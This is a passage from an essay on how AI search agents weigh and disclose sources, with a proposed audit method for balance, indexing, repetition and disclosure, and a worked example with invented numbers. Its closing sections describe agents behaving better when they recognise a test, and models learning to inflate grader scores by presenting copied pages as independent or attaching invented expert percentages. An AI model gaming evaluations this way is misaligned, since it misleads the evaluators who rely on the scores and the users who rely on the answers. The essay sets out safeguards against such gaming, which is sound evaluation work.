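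A developer may make this choice instead of the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI sets a stricter standard for ChatGPT, where other companies' customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that could keep users from forming informed opinions.

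### An emergency with thin evidence

Suppose a chemical warehouse burns overnight at the edge of a town. The fire service, the health ministry and the mayor announce that the smoke is harmless and that residents should stay at home. Their statements rest on three readings from one air monitor. Two university toxicologists reply that the warehouse stored a compound that the monitor can't detect and that nobody has measured. At midnight a resident asks a search agent whether it is safe to stay.

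| Approach | Likely answer | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to institutions | The smoke is harmless, so stay | All three officials relied on the same monitor |
| Represent serious views | Officials and two toxicologists disagree | Two people look like half the field, and residents flee for nothing |
| Judge the evidence | Nobody has measured the compound, so nobody knows | The model gets the chemistry wrong or believes an invented reading |
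| Use the resident's sources | Whatever the trusted sites report | Neighbours get opposite advice about the same smoke |

The existing rules don't settle the case. Wikipedia's guidance warns that later reports on breaking news may be more accurate, but an editor can wait for them and the resident has to decide tonight. The BBC's warning about false balance doesn't apply, because the officials agree and the scientists may not. Under OpenAI's rule, the officials' position has the advantage in acceptance, but neither side has the advantage in evidential support. OpenAI's separate rule for imminent danger is that the model should suggest safety precautions. In its example of a gas leak, the model suggests considering leaving and contacting the emergency services or the gas company. That wouldn't resolve this case, because the emergency services have already given their view and the question is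 whether it is right.

The rule about agency stories is more useful than it looks. Three officials who read the same monitor are one source, so their agreement adds little to the monitor's readings. If a search returned forty news articles quoting those officials, the articles would add nothing.

It also matters that the most likely view isn't always the one to act on. Suppose that staying in dangerous smoke would be 20 times as bad as leaving for no reason, and let *p* be the chance that the toxicologists are right. Leaving is the better choice if

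20 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/21 ≈ 4.8%

A resident who thinks there is a 10% chance that the toxicologists are right should therefore leave, even though the officials are probably right. The threshold would be even lower for someone with asthma. An answer that gave only the most probable view would leave out the chance that the toxicologists are right, which the decision depends on.

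A good reply in defense of deference is that the calculation leaves out the effects on other people. If thousands of people drive off at midnight, ambulances can't get through, and official advice exists partly to prevent that. This is a strong reason to pass on the officials' instruction, but it doesn't give them special authority on the compound.

The best answer would probably start with the instruction, including when it was issued and by whom. It would then explain that the assurance is based on three readings from a monitor that can't detect one of the stored chemicals, report what the toxicologists have pointed out, and name the measurement that would resolve the question. Even a model that mainly judges evidence would need to check that the toxicologists exist and work on air pollution, because anyone can invent two experts during an emergency.

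### Ratings, labels and disclosure

Some proposals give the reader more information about the sources instead of choosing among these positions. NewsGuard's browser extension shows its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. IPPR wants "nutrition labels" on AI-generated news. Sites could also be required to disclose who funds them.

A rating shown beside a link appears after the model has chosen its pages and written the answer, so it can only affect how the reader judges that answer. Developers could instead give the model ratings before it chooses, but the evidence on that is mixed. Background on each outlet helped automated fact-checkers deal with conflicting pages, but telling models to look for political bias in their sources strengthened the models' own political lean. Ratings would be more like the background than the instruction, since they would give the model information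 it might not have.

Readers give less reason for optimism. The people in Yang's data showed no preference for answers with better news sources. They saw no ratings, so a visible warning might have changed their preferences, or they might have ignored it along with the links. A paid extension also seems likely to attract people who already check sources.

The usual objection is that raters have their own biases, and the audits partly support this. Minici and colleagues found that whether Claude cited more or less reliable outlets than Google News depended on whose ratings they used. Building one rater's scores into a popular assistant would spread that rater's errors to all its users.

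One argument for published ratings is that search engines already rank outlets and models already favour some names, by criteria that outsiders can't read or appeal against. With a published rating, a wronged outlet at least has something to dispute. This argument is persuasive for standards that anyone can check, such as whether a site names its owner and prints corrections, but much less so for judgments about whether an outlet is fair. Combining the two in one score makes the checkable part harder to use. Rating whole outlets also repeats the mistake of judging an article by its publisher.

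IPPR's comparison with food is good because a list of ingredients lets people decide what to eat. The ingredients of an AI answer are the sources the model selected. None of the four big developers discloses these, and a list of citations is a poor substitute. If developers released the data, a label on the minimum wage answer might show that the model found thirty pages and used six, and that five of the six reported the same study. Most readers would learn more from that last figure than from a row of green ticks.

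Funding disclosures would have helped readers of the Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator. They would have helped readers of the Kalamazoo Beacon less, because whoever set up that site was evidently willing to hide. Wikipedia's editors are supposed to trace funding through front organisations, and a search agent could start to do the same with one extra query.

Knowing who funded a study doesn't show that its claims are false. A restaurant association may fund a sound study of wages and jobs, and so may a trade union. The funding is a reason for a model or a reader to open the study and read its methods more carefully.

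## How to test a search agent's sourcing

A developer can give its model a rule about due weight and still not know whether the model follows it. Research on newsrooms and models suggests seven criteria that a tester could check. For each test, the tester decides beforehand what would count as failure, then changes one thing and keeps the rest as fixed as possible.

| Criterion | What the tester does | What the tester records | What counts as failure |
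|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Pairs topics on which officials agree with topics on which they divide | The share of reported views that come from qualified critics outside government | The share drops when officials agree |
| Balance | Asks factual questions with a known expert split | The split that the answer conveys | It doesn't track the real split |
| Source effects | Swaps the names on two articles | Which article the agent follows | The agent follows the name to the weaker article |
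| Repetition | Adds copies of one report | The conclusion and its confidence | The copies change either |
| Dependence | Removes one source at a time | Whether the conclusion changes | The conclusion rests on one source and the answer doesn't mention it |
| Query slant | Asks neutral and leading versions of a question | The agent's queries, the pages it opens and its answer | The answer follows the wording |
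| Disclosure | Asks questions that attract interested sources | Whether the answer names the interest | The answer cites the source as if it were neutral |

Researchers have published versions of the tests for source effects, repetition, dependence and query slant, but most used invented facts, quiz questions or shopping requests. NewsGuard's audit of partisan sites is a partial precedent for the disclosure test. The indexing test adapts a method from newspaper research, but its use on search agents is a new proposal, as is the balance slope.

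### The balance slope

To measure balance, a tester needs factual questions on which the expert split is known and ranges from nearly even to nearly unanimous. Let *x* be the share of experts who hold one of the two main views, and *y* the share that the answer conveys. Summing over all the questions,

slope = Σ(x − 0.5)(y − 0.5) / Σ(x − 0.5)²

Subtracting 0.5 makes the result the same whichever of the two views the tester picks. The table shows three imaginary agents on five questions.

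| Experts who hold the majority view | Proportionate agent | Equal-time agent | Majority-only agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 50% | 100% |
| 65% | 65% | 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| 85% | 85% | 50% | 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| **Slope** | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Average gap between *x* and *y*** | 0 | 25 points | 25 points |

On a graph of a view's share of the answer against its share of support, the proportionate agent's answers lie on a diagonal line. The equal-time agent's answers lie on a flat line at one half, which shows false balance. The majority-only agent's answers jump from zero to one when a view gains a majority, so the agent leaves out every minority view.

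The tester needs the average gap as well as the slope. An agent that gives both sides equal space in half its answers and omits the minority view in the other half would have a slope of 0.76, which looks nearly proportionate, but its average gap per answer would be 25 points.

The closest published measure of *y* comes from *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models 28 debate questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. Another model then worked out how many words each answer spent on each argument from a prepared list, and whether the answer asserted the argument or raised it only to dismiss it. All eight models gave more space to libertarian arguments than authoritarian ones, and more to left-wing arguments than right-wing ones, even after allowing for a slight imbalance in the list. The study had no expert split to compare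 this with, so it can't show that the emphasis was wrong.

Word counts would also penalise a good answer for saying that 90 of 100 experts agree and then spending half its length on what the other ten have noticed. Graders should instead record the split the answer conveys, using the stated figure if there is one. Asking ordinary readers to estimate the split would be a harsher test. In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, people who read the 97% figure and then a falsely balanced article estimated 86%, which corresponds to a slope of 0.36 / 0.47 ≈ 0.77.

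### Building the reference distribution

The best source for *x* is a survey of experts. Before looking at the results, the tester should decide on the exact claim, who counts as qualified, how old the survey can be and how to treat people who are unsure. On Koehler's panel, 38% of economists agreed with a claim about the minimum wage, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain, so 51% of those who took a side agreed. A tester could use 51% for *x* and check separately whether the answer mentions the 27% who were uncertain.

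*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) lists five policy topics on which experts have a fairly stable consensus, and cites the surveys and reviews that support this. The topics are cutting carbon emissions, the safety of genetically modified organisms, free trade, water fluoridation and vaccination. A tester could use them for the nearly unanimous end of the scale, but some need rewording first. For example, "the need to reduce carbon emissions" combines a finding with a recommendation, so a tester could instead ask whether emissions are warming the climate.

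Small surveys are less of a problem than they might seem. If 90% of a random sample of 40 experts hold a view, the margin of error is about nine points either way. But if the reference shares for the five questions in the table were typically off by five points, a true slope of 1 would be measured as about 0.97. Choosing the wrong experts causes much larger errors, as the Oregon Petition shows.

Where there is no survey, a systematic review can show the range of findings. The tester should count independent datasets instead of papers. If 11 of 18 studies find small job losses, but five of those 11 analyse the same data, the count becomes 7 of 14, which is no longer a majority.

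Models can help people read a large literature. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used them to score the opinions in papers on high-temperature superconductivity, and the overall distribution hardly changed with a different prompt or model. But the consensus differed between families of materials and shifted over time, so a figure for the whole field could be wrong for a particular question. Scores can also be stable and still reproduce a bias in the literature.

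Models simulating experts are a poor substitute for real experts. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found only weak agreement between models that simulated security experts, and recommends using such simulations to explore ideas, not to replace experts' judgements.

If there is no survey or review, the tester can estimate a range for the share of specialists who accept a claim. Suppose the available evidence suggests that the share is between 60% and 90%. An answer that conveys an even split fails because 50% is outside the range, while one that conveys 75% passes. The tester should also give credit to an answer that states that nobody has measured expert opinion. *Super Research* (2026) similarly scores long reports on whether their certainty and spread of evidence match a prepared map of the research. Such a score depends on the map's accuracy, so the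 tester should publish the map and the reasons for it.

### A different standard for value questions

If a search agent is asked whether higher pay for most workers justifies some lost jobs, a better test of its answer is whether people on each side would accept its account of their view. The answer can't be checked against the share of experts who hold each view, because no such share exists for this question.

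Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, came close to this with about 1,200 Americans, 60 questions and eight models. Participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented it, and voted on other people's statements. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar views, and counted a group's view as represented if its members rated the answer at least 4 on average. The models represented only 35% to 41% of the views on average.

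The gun control question shows why the weighting matters. An answer that represented two of the six views would get an unweighted score of 0.33. But 61% of participants supported one of those views and 5% supported the other, so a score weighted by popularity would be 0.66. The unweighted score suits value questions better, since popularity doesn't make a value right, but it counts a very rare view as much as a common one. An audit could report both scores.

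The rating question isn't enough on its own, because people may feel well represented by an answer that caricatures their opponents, so the tester needs approval from every side. Approval also can't establish facts. Someone who believes that minimum wages never eliminate a single job might reject an accurate answer, so the tester should check factual claims separately. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should pair coverage of views with evidence that people hold them or regard them as defensible.

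Collecting human ratings for every new model is expensive. In the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, a model that predicted the ratings ranked the eight systems much as people did, with a correlation of 0.88. However, it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 0.33, while people gave it 0.23. Predicted ratings are good enough to screen early versions of a product but not to certify it.

### Testing for indexing

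Suppose economists are equally divided on two questions about wages, and the main political parties agree on one but are fighting over the other. The tester asks the agent both questions and, for each answer, lists every person or organisation whose view it reports. The answer's score is the share of those views that come from qualified critics of the government's position who work outside government. If the score is 25% on the question the parties are fighting over and 10% on the one they agree on, the drop is 15 percentage points.

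The tester first has to establish whether officials agree, which means looking beyond the administration. In Bennett's contra study, 180 of the 197 opposing official voices in the news came from Congress.

The tester should also count the critics in the pages the search returned. If the critics' share falls there too, the search results are too narrow and the agent needs to search more widely. If the share falls only in the answer, the agent is leaving out critics its search found.

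Matching the topics is the weak part of this test, since parties sometimes agree because the evidence is strong. An alternative is to choose an issue on which officials came to agree while expert opinion stayed the same, and run the agent on archived pages from before and after the agreement. But the model may have learned about the agreement in training, which would affect its answers from the earlier pages.

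### Names, copies and missing pages

For the remaining tests of evidence, the tester saves the pages from an ordinary run and gives them back to the agent with one change.

To test whether a source's name affects an agent's choice between two articles, the tester needs to know which article has the better evidence. Graders should judge this without seeing where the articles came from, as the grader in Song and colleagues' shopping study did. The most informative test puts the better-known name on the weaker article, because a name is a reasonable basis for choosing only when the evidence is equally good.

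Testers should check separately for repetition because deployed systems often present copies of a source as additional support. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers that had passed a correctness check, all from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. Of these, 33.2% cited several web addresses that traced back to a single original source.

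A tester can add two copies of one report under different outlets' names, reworded to resemble real republication more closely than exact copies would. In a separate run, the tester adds an independent report. The agent should give weight to the independent report and none to the copies. If it ignores the independent report too, it was not swayed by repetition, but it may not be weighing evidence at all.

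In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) define dependence in a way that carries over to search. They give a model a question with some added information, such as a retrieved passage or a user's suggestion, then remove that information and ask four more times. The information counts as influential if the model first gave the answer it supported and then gave that answer at most once in the four repeats. If the model still gives that answer three or four times, the information counts as not influential. They leave two out of four unscored because it is too close to call.

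An answer can reasonably depend on one source, since one excellent study can settle a question, but hiding that dependence is a failure, and models often do it. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the 11 frontier models that Zhou and colleagues tested acknowledged it in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 acknowledged it in 55%, but it also credited the user in 23% of cases where the suggestion had made no difference. Training raised one small model's score from 0.49 to 0.86 on a measure that combines both errors, failing to credit the user and crediting the user wrongly, where guessing scores 0.50.

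Removing one page at a time fails when several pages contain the same finding, because the agent can reach the same conclusion from the others or from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) measured how well this method shows where a model's claims came from. Across six models, the method scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tester should therefore also remove every page that derives from one report, and then every page that the answer cites. If the agent still reaches the same conclusion without the cited pages, they probably didn't determine it.

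### Leading questions and interested sources

To test query slant, the tester asks a question in three ways: "Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs?", "Why does raising the minimum wage destroy jobs?" and "Why is it a myth that raising the minimum wage costs jobs?" The score is the difference between the expert splits described in the answers to the two leading questions. The agent's search queries help explain the score. Xiao and Yu classified each query by whether it returned more documents for one side or the other, which is more objective than judging its wording.

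This test should cover both settled and open questions, because an agent could hold firm on settled science and still follow the user's view on an open question. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer of the views in a crowd's responses once they knew what the user believed. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that three open models did not drift towards false balance when users expressed doubts about climate science, vaccines or evolution.

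To test whether an agent discloses its sources' interests, the tester chooses questions on which an interested party publishes a lot, such as a restaurant association on wages. Before running the questions, the tester uses company registers and funding statements to list the interested sources. The tester then checks which of these sources the answer cites and scores the agent on the share whose interest the answer names. The tester also has to count false alarms, since an agent could otherwise get full marks by calling every source biased.

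### Can models grade the answers?

A large audit produces too many answers for people to code, so most auditors use a model to grade them. Human coders are also an imperfect standard. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as supporting, opposing or neutral, and all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. On the same 200 answers in *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the average correlation was 0.77 between human coders and 0.79 between models.

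Models judge stance more reliably on whole texts than on single passages. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026), three models rated quotations from scientific papers on a seven-step scale. Their scores for whole articles correlated at 0.96 to 0.97, while their agreement on single quotations was 0.76. This favours measures such as the balance slope, which combines one judgement per answer across many answers.

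Combining answers doesn't remove errors that all lean the same way. The model grader in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) came within one step of a human coder's rating on 92.5% of 1,473 texts, but where the two differed, it mostly rated the text as more extreme. If a grader overstated every departure from an even split by 50%, an agent with a true slope of 0.6 would score 0.9 and might pass.

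A model grader's errors can also depend on the label or the topic. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI feedback on American regulations, found that four other models confirmed only 18% to 33% of its grader's "opposing" labels. When two graders both judged that a passage took a side, they agreed on which side 71% to 84% of the time. The graders were better at identifying which side a passage took than at judging whether it took one. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that model judges leaned towards their own preferred stance on questions without a consensus.

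Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan give a good example of how to check a grader. Two people independently labelled 200 items for each task. The grading model agreed with each of them on whether an answer raised an argument slightly more than they agreed with each other. An auditor could also hide the agent's name, use graders from two developers, and include some answers written to convey a known split, which would expose a grader that exaggerates. The reference labels need checking too. Liu and colleagues reviewed 50 apparent mistakes by ConflictScore and found that 28 were faults in the reference labels.

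### A small worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester asks an agent 20 factual questions with known expert splits, five times each. The questions form ten pairs matched by expert split, and in each pair officials agree on one question and disagree on the other. The tester then replays the saved pages with names swapped, copies added or sources removed, and asks leading versions of the questions. The agent passes a criterion if the whole 95% interval meets the threshold, and fails if the whole interval misses it.

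| Measure | Score | 95% interval | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration: effective number of outlets cited, divided by the number in the search results | 0.93 | 0.84 to 1.02 | At least 0.8 | Pass |
| Balance: slope | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 0.8 to 1.2 | Fail |
| Indexing: drop in outside critics' share when officials agree | 9 points | −2 to 20 | At most 5 | Unclear |
| Source effects: rise in how often the agent follows the weaker article under a better-known name | 4 points | 1 to 7 | At most 10 | Pass |
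| Repetition: shift in the conveyed split after two copies | 16 points | 11 to 21 | At most 5 | Fail |
| Dependence: answers that rest on one source without mentioning it | 12% | 5% to 19% | At most 10% | Unclear |
| Query slant: difference between opposite leading questions | 6 points | 3 to 9 | At most 10 | Pass |
| Disclosure: interested sources whose interest the answer names | 35% | 21% to 49% | At least 90% | Fail |

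The agent spreads its citations over the equivalent of 14 equally cited outlets, nearly as many as the 15 in its search results, so it would pass an audit that measured only concentration. But many of those outlets quote one expert on each side, and the agent does the same. On questions where 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% of experts hold the majority view, its answers suggest that 52%, 55%, 57%, 60% and 62% do, respectively. A reader who asks about a nearly settled question therefore gets a varied list of reputable sources and the impression that experts are divided.

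An average of the eight scores would hide this. The pass marks are also judgement calls, so the tester should publish them before the results.

The intervals have to reflect the fact that five answers to one question resemble each other. Song and colleagues dealt with the same problem by resampling whole requests instead of single choices. For a score that is a simple average, the standard error is

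√((b² + w² / r) / n)

where *b* is the standard deviation between questions, *w* the standard deviation between runs of one question, *r* the number of runs and *n* the number of questions. Suppose *b* is 18 points and *w* is 20.

- 20 questions, 5 runs each: 4.5 points
- 20 questions, 50 runs each: 4.1 points
- 40 questions, 5 runs each: 3.2 points

Doubling the number of questions improves precision more than running each one ten times as often. Treating the 100 original answers as independent would give an uncertainty of 2.7 points, making the audit look far more precise than it is. The indexing result is unclear mainly because it is based on only ten pairs.

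### What could spoil the results

Swapping names, adding copies and removing pages require control over what the agent reads. Developers have that control, and outsiders can get it by connecting a model to their own search tool, but then they are testing the model rather than the product the public uses. In the consumer apps, outsiders can still test balance, indexing and disclosure, and compare answers to leading questions. But they usually can't see the agent's search queries, as Schulte and colleagues point out, so if an answer follows the user's wording, they can't tell whether the search or the writing is the cause.

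The web also changes between runs. If an agent scores better in September than in March, the agent may have improved or someone may have published a good review in June. An audit needs both a saved set of pages, to compare agents fairly, and live searches, to show what users currently get. On the live web, the tester should alternate the neutral and leading questions within minutes of each other. The tester also needs to replace outdated expert surveys, or an agent will lose marks for finding newer evidence.

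Agents may behave better when they recognise a test, and planted pages can reveal one. Zhao and colleagues matched their planted documents to the style of the surrounding pages, inserted them at random positions, and kept the amount of planted material constant across the types of test. Testers can also compare planted cases with natural ones, such as a real news agency story that ten sites republished. If the agent discounts the planted copies but counts the natural ones as separate sources, its score on the planted test doesn't reflect its normal behaviour.

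Developers can also train their models on the score. Zhao and colleagues grade answers on a seven-level scale. Its criteria, in order, are whether an answer cites a relevant page, has several sources, has independent ones, identifies conflicts, combines or attributes the evidence properly, and weighs conflicting sources sensibly. Using this score as the only reward, they raised a small model's average from 2.83 to 4.19, as measured by a separate grader. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly trains models to cover a wider range of views.

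But a model can learn to get higher scores from the grader without sourcing its answers any better. To detect this, Zhao and colleagues calculate an "honest ceiling" for each question, the highest score a truthful answer can get. If all the supporting pages derive from one report, the ceiling is 3, so a higher score means that the grader made a mistake or the model learned to present copies as independent support.

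The balance slope needs a similar safeguard, because an agent could raise its score by attaching a plausible percentage of experts to every answer. Graders should check that each figure has a source and count an invented figure as a failure, even if it is close to the true one. The tester can also keep some questions secret, replace them regularly, and include several on which nobody has surveyed the experts, where the right answer contains no percentage.
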